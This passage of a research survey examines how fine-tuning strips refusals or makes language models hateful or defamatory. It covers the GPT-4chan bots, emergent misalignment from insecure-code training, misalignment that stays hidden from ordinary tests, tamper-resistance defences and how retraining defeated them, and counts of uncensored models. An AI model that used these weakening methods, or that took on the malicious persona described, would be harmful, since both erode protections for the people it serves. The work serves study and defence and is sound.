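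So these models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. That distinction appears to have had less influence on the model's choice of first word, but a probe can't confirm this because it detects what information is present, not how the model uses it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method, finding that harmless fine-tuning leaves the internal representation of safety largely intact but disrupts the late stages of the network that turn it into a refusal.

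It is less clear why harmless training, such as teaching a model to summarise, should disturb those stages when there are billions of other weights to change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training may avoid the weights behind refusals at first, but that the curvature of the problem gradually steers it towards them, and that the damage grows with the fourth power of training time.

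A fourth-power law would predict that only about 0.02% of the final damage has occurred an eighth of the way through a run. In a subset of the runs that weakened refusals, Cao and colleagues found that compliance had by then risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. This does not refute the law, which describes a mathematical loss rather than a rate of compliance, but it suggests that the theory leaves out much of what happens in practice.

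A developer that keeps a model's weights private can counter the accidental loss of refusals. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the model complied with fewer unsafe requests afterward. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, probably because ten of the test requests asked for political persuasion. They had to drop those ten. No developer makes such checks when someone fine-tunes a copy of a model on their own computer.

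### Lost ability and misleading scores

Removing refusals too aggressively can damage a model's other abilities. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness without limiting the loss of ability, one eight-billion-parameter model's score on their knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The model was rated very harmful but was probably of little use. With the limit in place, they could still make every model comply. People can also suppress refusals by editing the weights directly, without training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that this did not lower the quality of replies, whereas fine-tuning sometimes did.

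Fine-tuning on harmless tasks can do worse damage than this. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models on various tasks, two of which called for one-word or one-letter answers. Some of the resulting models then gave one-letter answers to everything, including requests for dangerous help. Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these harmless replies, such as "C", unsafe, probably because they were unlike anything in its training data.

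A judge that mistakes nonsense for harmful replies can badly distort the results. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one model's rate of harmful replies appeared to rise from 6.8% to 35.8%, but much of that increase may have come from the judge misreading nonsense. Counting refusals does not solve the problem, because a simple count would treat a meaningless reply as compliance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, next to any safety score. Cao and colleagues gave their judges a separate category for incoherent text.

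Even when a fine-tuned model replies coherently, whether it appears less safe can depend on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on school mathematics. It was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Across their experiments, harmful replies generally increased during the first pass or two through the data and then declined. One model that started with a high rate of harmful replies, 27.0%, finished its mathematics training at 8.5%. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, but not always, and one score from one run is poor evidence either way.

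A model that answers every question with one letter is useless for any kind of writing, but one that has become a tenth worse at science questions could still write a fluent paragraph accusing Mr Pennefold of theft. It would normally do so only when asked, because removing a model's refusals does not necessarily bias it towards hateful or partisan text.

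## How a model is trained towards hateful or defamatory text

Further training can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, write hateful text when nobody has asked for it, or repeat a particular falsehood about a person. Each change can occur without the others, because the training rewards something different in each case.

### What the training rewards

The arithmetic is the same for all of them. Given a prompt x and an example reply y, fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

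L = −Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_<t),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the reply, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives the example reply a higher probability. Nothing in the formula measures whether the reply is true or decent, so the outcome depends on the examples. (Reinforcement learning uses a grader's scores instead.)

Training a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers trains it to comply with such requests. The model will then write abuse when a user asks for it, but it will usually still give sensible answers to ordinary questions, such as one about roses.

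A model becomes hateful by default when abusive replies follow ordinary prompts in its training text. Suppose a fraction f of the replies in some context are abusive, and the model gives abuse a probability p. The average loss on that choice is

−f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = f. A model that fits a forum where three replies in ten are abusive will therefore be abusive about three times in ten, at least when its prompt looks like a forum thread. A partisan slant can arise in the same way, which is presumably why the operator of CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, wanted to train a model on Russian state news.

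Training a model to repeat a planted falsehood rewards it for producing a few particular words after a name. The loss would be low if the model gave a high probability to the raffle accusation whenever a question mentioned Osric Pennefold, the invented treasurer. A model that had only memorised one sentence might not repeat the claim when the question was worded differently. If the training worked, the model could still be polite and refuse harmful requests, so tests for toxicity or lost refusals would miss the change.

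It is often impossible to tell from the output which change somebody made, or whether they trained the model at all. Siegel, for example, could not establish what training lay behind the altered LLaMA models in his screenshots. Some 4chan users used Character.AI, an online service, to make chatbots that caricatured minorities, presumably by writing instructions for the character, since they had no access to the service's weights.

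### GPT-4chan

The best-documented case of deliberate training on hateful text is GPT-4chan. On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, released a video about a model he had trained to write like users of 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where racist and misogynist posts are common. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, he fine-tuned it on about 134.5 million posts made over roughly three and a half years, from 2016 to 2019. Some accounts give 3.3 million instead, but that is the number of threads.

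Kilcher started with GPT-J, a base model with openly published weights, so he didn't need leaked weights and had no safety training to remove. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who criticised the project, pointed out that GPT-3 had guardrails against this sort of use.

Kilcher then let nine bots post on the board without telling its users. They posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours, or once per bot every 52 seconds, and made more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). Other accounts give a total of 30,000 because they cover a longer period; The Gradient (2022) gives both the one-day figure and a total of more than 30,000 over several days. Analytics India Magazine's figure of 1,500 a day is probably a misprint. After a few days, users worked out that they were dealing with bots,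 and Kilcher adjusted the bots and sent them back (Vee, *Automated Trolling*, 2022).

The model produced hateful text without being asked for it. In *Decision to Post*, Cramer, who wrote on the model's Hugging Face page as KCramer, gave it four harmless tweets to respond to and got offensive or conspiratorial text three times. Four trials are too few to estimate a rate, but a model that had only lost its refusals would not normally respond to harmless tweets this way.

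Kilcher also said that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, based on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to catch models that repeat popular misconceptions. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the multiple-choice version, but all three did worse than random guessing. As The Gradient points out, a model can improve on such a test by forgetting. For example, if a model is right 20% of the time where guessing would score 25%, fine-tuning that makes it answer half the questions at random would raise its score to 22.5% without teaching it anything true.

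GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers, but that version of the test counts evasive or irrelevant answers as truthful. Kilcher later argued that he had meant to expose the benchmark's flaws. Vee accepts this as a legitimate contribution to research, while The Gradient objects that Kilcher had not presented the result that way.

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before he uploaded the weights there. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, called for restricted access and argued that the bots had been an experiment on people without their consent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, agreed that the posting was inappropriate, but at first he kept the model available for research, with warnings and without the on-page demonstration. The company then quickly released a feature for restricting access to a model, and soon afterwards disabled access to GPT-4chan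 altogether. Its notice listed defamation, hate speech and harassment among the model's misuses. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and copies were available elsewhere.

On 21 June Percy Liang, a computer scientist, and Rob Reich, a political scientist, both at Stanford, circulated an open letter condemning the deployment. It had 360 signatures by 5 July. The letter said that Kilcher "undermines the responsible practice of AI science", as AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reported. The signatories accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech to study or detect it, but objected that Kilcher had released bots that passed as people and posted tens of thousands of hateful comments. Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but thought that a letter against one independent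 researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

Kilcher had answered his earlier critics before the letter appeared. He called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling" and said that nobody on such a hostile board had been hurt. Fortune (2022) reported that he had warned users the model was "quite vile" but defended the experiment for starting a discussion about bots. He also asked for an example of a concrete harm that people could not have caused with GPT-J or a list of swear words. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, replied that the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it to happen. Keyes seems right about the decision to release the model, but this argument does not establish how much harm the release did.

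Kilcher defended the model partly by saying it is "quite hard to make GPT-4chan say something targeted". He offered no test of this, but it is plausible because a base model trained on forum threads has learned to continue threads, not to follow instructions. Such a model would be better suited to flooding a forum with abuse than to accusing a chosen person. The Gradient argues that publishing the model still saved work for anyone who wanted to build a bot to target a particular person or group.

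### Toxic text in base training

Kilcher added 4chan posts to a model that had finished its base training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, included 4chan text in the base training. They trained versions of a small Olmo model, with one billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan text, up to 25%. They also tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below, from 0 to 100, are Perspective API's ratings of the models' responses to a set of prompts that includes toxic statements about 13 demographic groups.

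| Treatment after base training | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic text | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering means changing a model's internal numbers while it writes, here to push them away from a pattern associated with toxicity. The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic than it after every treatment.

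Li and colleagues explain this with geometry. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length one. Entanglement is 0 if the concept is at right angles to every other, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Pushing a model away from an entangled concept disturbs the concepts that overlap with it. In a toy model, more examples of a rare concept reduced its entanglement. In the Olmo models, the researchers used probes to look for toxicity, and these were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model with the most 4chan text. That fits the explanation, although a gap of one point is modest support for it.

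Under steering, toxicity began to rise again once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for the model trained on 4chan. Weak steering made that model's predictions only very slightly worse.

A bigger difficulty for published weights is that all these treatments come after base training. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the steering and try to undo the preference training, which would leave them with the more toxic of the two base models. Li and colleagues tested attacks with specially constructed prompts, which under strong steering succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan-trained model and 46% against the clean one. They did not test hostile retraining. Their result is therefore most useful to a developer that runs its own model. A developer that publishes weights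 has more reason to remove toxic text from the start, as the Apertus team did.

Cleaning the training data thoroughly is hard because a model can combine things it learned separately. KhudaBukhsh, a researcher quoted by Good Morning America, suggests that a model may learn from harmless text that killing pests is acceptable, and learn from other text to compare a group of people to pests. Together these can lead it to endorse violence against the group.

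### Hostility from unrelated training

Models can also become hostile after training on text that contains no hate. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. None of the examples mentioned that the code was insecure. When asked about unrelated subjects, the retrained GPT-4o sometimes praised the Nazis, called for AI to enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave clearly malicious answers to 20% of a selected group of questions and 5.9% of a larger group, whereas the original model almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment.

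They also compared these models with others fine-tuned to stop refusing. The models without refusals gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, while the insecure-code model still refused to give a recipe for napalm. So losing refusals and becoming hostile can each happen without the other.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in many models, often at higher rates. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it at OpenAI by training on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Wang and colleagues also describe another team's work, in which a 14-billion-weight model gave malicious answers 40% of the time and was coherent 99% of the time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing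 Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial material raised the rate for a 70-billion-weight Llama model from zero to 40.7%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found rates between 17% and 35% in four open-weight models trained on subtly harmful advice, compared with less than 0.5% after good advice.

The leading explanation is that base training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes an unpleasant one more prominent. In an invented illustration, a model writes as a malicious character 1% of the time and as a helpful one otherwise. The malicious character gives bad advice in 90% of its replies and the helpful one in 10%. If training reweights the characters by how well they predict the examples, each piece of bad advice multiplies the odds of the malicious character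 by nine. After three examples the odds are

(0.01 / 0.99) × 9³ ≈ 7.4,

or a probability of about 88%. The malicious character then answers questions on every subject, including those that never appeared in the training. Real training is slower and messier than this, but the illustration shows how narrow examples could have a broad effect.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. One internal feature, named the "toxic persona", was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models less malicious. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of refusals cannot explain it.

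The effect of the narrow training also depends on the question the model is asked. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before this training could help predict how malicious its answer would be afterwards.

Human-written text has a much weaker effect than text written by a model. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the malicious features, and found many about villains and domination. Chat models fine-tuned on cleaned-up versions of these documents gave malicious answers less than 5% of the time and often became incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the documents raised the rate to about 10%, with few incoherent replies. It is unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording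 caused the difference.

This does not conflict with GPT-4chan, which Kilcher trained on millions of posts rather than a thousand documents. His model only had to write more posts of the same kind, not carry a character over from one task to another. The result suggests that a small collection of hateful posts may turn a chat model into a poor imitation of a forum user rather than a fluent assistant with hateful opinions.

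Researchers also disagree about how easily emergent misalignment can be reversed. Wang and colleagues reduced an insecure-code model's malicious answers to 0.1% with about 120 examples of good code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that such a result can be misleading. After they gave insecure-code models up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models could pass the usual test but still give malicious answers when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks. Mixing in good examples from the start had a similar effect. A GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code gave malicious answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 25% of the time when it had to format its answers like code. Even 5% insecure code was enough to produce some malicious answers. An outsider who tests a modified model with ordinary questions could easily miss the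 remaining misalignment.

The tests behind these percentages count any malicious or unethical answer, not only hate speech, and more than a third of the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used were about health or dangerous activities. Some answers to the other questions were hateful. *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (Bownds, 2025) reprints a newspaper opinion piece by two executives of AE Studio, an AI company, who report that GPT-4o produced text about killing ethnic groups after about $10 of further training. An opinion piece is weaker evidence than a full experiment, but the report is consistent with the praise of Nazis that Betley's team saw.

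Someone who wants a hateful model has little reason to rely on emergent misalignment, since the result is erratic and most answers remain ordinary. It is a bigger concern for people who train on flawed data in good faith. It could also help someone trying to make a hateful model through a developer's fine-tuning service, because training data containing bad car advice may pass a check that would catch racial abuse.

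### Why defamation needs so little training

The user supplies the accusation against Mr Pennefold, so the model only has to write it up as a plausible news story, which it learned to do in its ordinary training. Training it on hateful text would be unnecessary and could make it less useful, because readers are more likely to believe a false accusation written in a sober style. GPT-4chan, by Kilcher's account, could also hardly stay on a target.

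Even removing the refusals may be unnecessary. A safety-trained model may refuse if the user admits that the story is false or asks for a smear. But an honest member of the gardening club who had found a real theft might ask for help with the same story, and the model cannot tell the two requests apart without the club's accounts. Refusing every such request would stop the liar, but it would also make the model useless to people with true complaints.

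Emergent misalignment can make a model less honest in general. For example, the Llama model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after it was trained on risky financial material. But this doesn't teach the model any particular falsehood about Mr Pennefold, so the user would still have to supply one.

Training a model to repeat the accusation makes sense only if other people will ask that model about Mr Pennefold. The trainer would have to persuade them to use that copy, which is much harder than posting an article. Someone who already runs a public chatbot could put the claim in its system prompt instead. The main advantage of training in a falsehood is that it would be hard to recognise as deliberate, because models already get many factual questions wrong by accident.

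## Attempts to build weights that resist harmful retraining

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to make them hard to retrain for harmful purposes, which researchers call tamper resistance. Some researchers train the model against a simulated attacker, and others leave dangerous material out of the original training data. Both approaches have been better at blocking specialised knowledge, such as virology, than the abilities needed to write hateful or defamatory text.

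### Training against a simulated attacker

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) put one training process inside another. In the inner process, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful material for 64 steps, each step being one update to the weights. In the outer process, the defender measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. The main experiments repeated this cycle 750 times, with attackers that trained in different ways. In symbols, the defender looks for the weights θ that minimise

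λ₁ × E[ L_safe( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ × L_keep(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attacker has trained them, and E for the average over attackers. L_safe is high when the attacked copy does what the attacker wanted. L_keep is high when the model has become worse at ordinary tasks before any attack. The two λs set how much each term counts. Without L_keep, the defender could get a low loss by replacing the weights with random numbers.

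Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the outcome of 64 later steps would take a great deal of computation. As a shortcut, Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They work out which change would make the attacked copy safer and apply that change to the starting weights.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L_safe. When the researchers rewarded the defender for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, the errors shot up for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding the defender for making the attacked copy's next-word predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, holding the attacker back for all 64 steps.

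A defence that holds for 64 steps may still fail later. In an invented example, each step of retraining normally closes 10% of the gap between the model and the attacker's goal, and a defence cuts this to 0.1%. After 64 steps the remaining gap is

0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.001 without the defence, and 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.94 with it,

so the defence looks excellent. After 5,000 steps the defended gap is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, and the attacker has almost everything.

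Tamirisa and colleagues therefore tested attacks, usually of 500 steps, that were longer than those they had trained against. An undefended Llama 3 model with eight billion weights scored 70.5% on a set of biosecurity questions. The defended version scored 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and averaged 35.2% across 26 kinds of retraining. Retraining brought models with other defences back above 60%. The protection lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects tested.

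They also tried to protect refusals, which matter more for hateful text, but the results were much weaker. After five kinds of retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the defended model and 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3. The defence also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What independent tests found

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) at Princeton and Google soon retested the published biosecurity model. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported that two of the three failed completely, but in the new tests the best run of each attack brought the score above 60%, close to the undefended model's. Much of the resistance came from instability at the start of retraining, which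 could ruin the attacker's copy. An attacker who got past this stage met little further difficulty.

Qi and colleagues examined a version of the method's paper that claimed resistance to 5,000 retraining steps. A later version cites their work and claims resistance to only hundreds.

Qi and colleagues also found that an early release of the defended model had kept more of its knowledge than its test score suggested. It scored about 25% on bare questions but over 45% when the same questions were put in its usual chat format. A second release fixed this, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish, and it scored 4.8% on school mathematics, down from 74.4% for the undefended model. Blocking one kind of dangerous knowledge had also apparently weakened the model's other refusals, since it complied with 32.2% of the harmful requests in a general test,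 compared with 22.2% for the undefended model.

A second defence, which pushes a model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise, had seemed better at preserving refusals. Its developers reported that a Llama 2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. But their software always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the test five times, the worst results were about as harmful as those from an undefended model. The worst run matters most because an attacker can try several times and keep the version that works.

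Later tests gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues, whose trials of 21 open models showed how easily refusals can be removed, also applied seven published defences to three models with eight billion weights each. None of the defences withstood full-strength retraining. The simulated-attacker method lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to below 10%, and retraining still made those models harmful.

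Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, a short one in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. With careful tuning, one of them cut an attacked Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help someone whose training data accidentally contains a little abuse, but a person who wants an abusive model can use as many harmful examples as they like.

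According to Casper and colleagues, developers of such defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers find that even the best last only several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the lower figure. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should state exactly which attacks a defence covers, as makers of safes do. For example, one standard safe rating means only that an expert with common burglary tools will need more than 15 minutes to break in.

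### Leaving material out of the original training

A model that has never learned something may be harder to retrain to produce it than one that has learned to hide it. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They flagged every training document that contained at least two terms linked to biological threats. In the stricter version they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. In the milder version they used a classifier to restore some harmless ones in the final stage of training. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

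The unfiltered model scored 43.6% on biosecurity questions that were hard to answer by guessing, and the mildly filtered one scored 33.9%, while chance was 25%. Their general knowledge scores differed by only about a point. The researchers then retrained the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best defences added after training. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge.

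Filtering does not prevent a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Another defence, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied passages at once.

Retraining of this length is also cheap. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which costs roughly $70 at $2 per processor-hour, although a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily run more steps, and expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. These tests draw on a collection of biology, chemistry and hacking material and questions, which its creators reported spending over $200,000 to build.

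In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) combined filtering with training against the filtered material. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. Then, once every 50 steps, they used some of the removed documents to train the model to predict medical text worse. They measured how much medical text an attacker had to train the model on before it could predict medical research papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

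| Defence | Millions of tokens needed, 113-million-weight model | Millions of tokens needed, 1.03-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| The same, with unlearning added after training | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering individual words | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

(*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual words.) In the largest model, suppression raised the attacker's work about twentyfold compared with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with each increase in size. That is encouraging, but the attacker still needs only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text used to train that model. By the 6 × N × D rule, the retraining takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is roughly half a minute on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

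These numbers are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measure different things. Predicting medical prose depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can probably relearn quickly, while answering the biosecurity questions required specific facts. Consistent with this, Glarou and Jaggi found that after a longer attack, their largest suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one.

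### Why this works less well for hate and defamation

*Deep Ignorance* also includes an experiment that is closer to hateful text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models from another team to comply with harmful requests. One of the models had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. On average, it was only slightly more resistant than the other model, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. The models were small, with 1.7 billion weights, and the test covered harmful requests in general, so the experiment is limited evidence about hate speech and no direct evidence about defamation.

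The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training text, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that some toxic training text can make a model easier to detoxify later. The suggestion is still a hypothesis, but there are good reasons to expect it to hold for hate speech. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, even though it cannot derive an obscure laboratory result from general reading. Removing every text that teaches contempt, comparison or blame would also remove much of history, fiction and news.

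Hateful training material is easy to find, whereas a shortage of material might slow down a bioweapons project. Kilcher made GPT-4chan from more than a hundred million public posts. Filtering the training data could still leave a model ignorant of a particular movement's slogans and coded phrases, which might make its propaganda less convincing. But a user could put those phrases in the prompt, just as the testers of *Deep Ignorance* supplied the missing biology.

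Filtering training data works even less well against defamation, because the accuser supplies the name and the accusation. No list of forbidden terms could identify the training documents that teach a model to write accusations, since false accusations use the same words as accurate court reports. Making refusals impossible to remove would not help much more, because the model still could not distinguish false accusations from true ones.

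Few developers report testing their own models against harmful retraining. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published such tests done before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that major developers have begun to use tamper-resistance methods, but lists their real-world effectiveness as a gap in the evidence. Most published tests concentrate on fine-tuning, but Tse and colleagues write that a full test would have to cover every way of changing a model, including merging it with another and training a new model on its answers.

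### Repairs for a willing owner

Other methods restore refusals that a model has lost. These have worked better because the person holding the weights wants them to succeed. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical text may accidentally weaken its refusals and would want to restore them.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, aim to restore safety in fine-tuned models with a single edit to the weights. They find the internal signal that accompanies refusals in the original model and strengthen it in the fine-tuned copy, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful requests. They tested the method on five versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance.

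A finance version of Gemma improved most. The repair reduced its compliance with ordinary harmful requests from 21% to zero, and with harmful requests about finance from 71.8% to 7.0%. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The results for Llama were weaker. When tested with hostile prompts generated by one automated method, the legal version still complied 43% of the time, down from 66%.

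The repair needs no further training and no examples of harmful legal or financial requests, so it would suit a small organisation. It offers no protection against an owner who removed the model's refusals on purpose. That owner would have no reason to apply the repair, and could remove the refusals again if somebody else applied it. Chhabra and colleagues built their method on earlier research showing that removing the same signal from the weights disables refusals.

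## How many modified models circulate and what they have been used for

Anyone who wants a model without refusals can usually download one that someone else has modified. Researchers have counted thousands of these modified models on Hugging Face, but it is much harder to find out who uses them and for what. The best-documented political case is CopyCop. Its operators probably used a modified model to rewrite news in bulk, but its most damaging accusations were probably prepared by people.

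### Three counts

Sokhansanj (*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words used to advertise that a model doesn't refuse requests. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories, which usually hold one model each, from 1,303 accounts. They made up about 0.4% of the models on the site. Most of the accounts seemed to belong to individuals or small teams, and the five most popular accounts received 60.6% of the recorded downloads. The most common model size was about eight billion weights, stored in a file of about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good home graphics card.

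Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 models without safeguards. They gathered 17,104 candidates and recorded which earlier models and training sets each one came from. A classifier then used these links to judge each model, so it could often identify a model without safeguards even when the model's description did not reveal this. On models whose status the researchers already knew, the classifier was right about 99% of the time, while a simple keyword search was right 74% of the time. Sokhansanj's keyword count is therefore probably only approximate.

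In May 2026 Michigan Public reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by editing the weights directly, up from about 600 in 2024. This is the newest figure, and it covers only that method of modification. According to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, these models now outnumber those modified in other ways. The number has grown partly because free software has automated the work, which once needed a senior specialist and can now take a few minutes on a cheap laptop.

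### Why the counts do not measure misuse

The two 2025 counts include many copies of the same models. About 75% of the models that Lin and colleagues found were quantised versions of others, so a popular modified model can appear on many separate pages.

Lin and colleagues also counted models that nobody had modified. Their most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from Mistral. The models in their set averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Seven original releases from Mistral and from EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J, account for roughly 40% of that total. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so the search probably also caught some models made for games and fiction.

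Download figures are also a poor guide to the number of users. A program that fetches a model every time it starts on a rented server adds a download each time, while a public service can answer thousands of people from one copy. Lin and colleagues describe a sexual role-play service that ran on modified models and had more than 14,000 active users, who did not need to download anything. The 43.1 million downloads that Sokhansanj recorded for all 8,608 repositories are also not many by the site's standards, since one ordinary model from the Qwen family had 38.4 million.

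The descriptions that modifiers write for their models offer some indirect evidence of what users ask for, which even an exact count of users would not show. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models whose descriptions mentioned sexual role-play and 832 that mentioned violent content. Only 238, or about 2%, mentioned hateful or insulting speech. A model can write hateful text even if its description doesn't mention it, so these counts are better evidence of demand than of what the models can do.

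Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern among 52 websites that used these models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers had no category for hate or political propaganda. They drew part of their sample from directories of sexual chatbots, which must have raised the number of sexual role-play sites. They also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, of which 32 concerned models without safeguards, again mostly for sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking.

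Other evidence is anecdotal. Michigan Public mentions people on X who said they had used modified models to generate pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives. Neither example involves hateful text or false accusations.

### How modified models behave in tests

Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, counting partial compliance. GPT-5 classified the replies, and its labels matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.3% of a sample of 300. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. The 20 models were chosen mainly for size, recency and variety, so the average does not describe what a typical downloader gets.

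Compliance rose least for requests for prejudiced content, such as arguments that one sex is less capable than the other. Sokhansanj suggests that modifiers may care less about these requests. But the study classified Holocaust denial and antisemitic conspiracy theories as misinformation, so its figure for prejudice covers only some kinds of hateful text.

Lin and colleagues also found that hateful requests met more resistance than most. They tested 84 models without safeguards and 22 with them.

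| Type of request | Answered by models without safeguards | Answered by models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, insults and violence | 53.3% | 19.3% |
| Political campaigning | 81.4% | 22.1% |
| All 11 types | 69.3% | 23.1% |

Any reply counted as an answer unless it contained one of 227 stock refusal phrases, so some of the "answers" may have been nonsense or refusals in unusual words.

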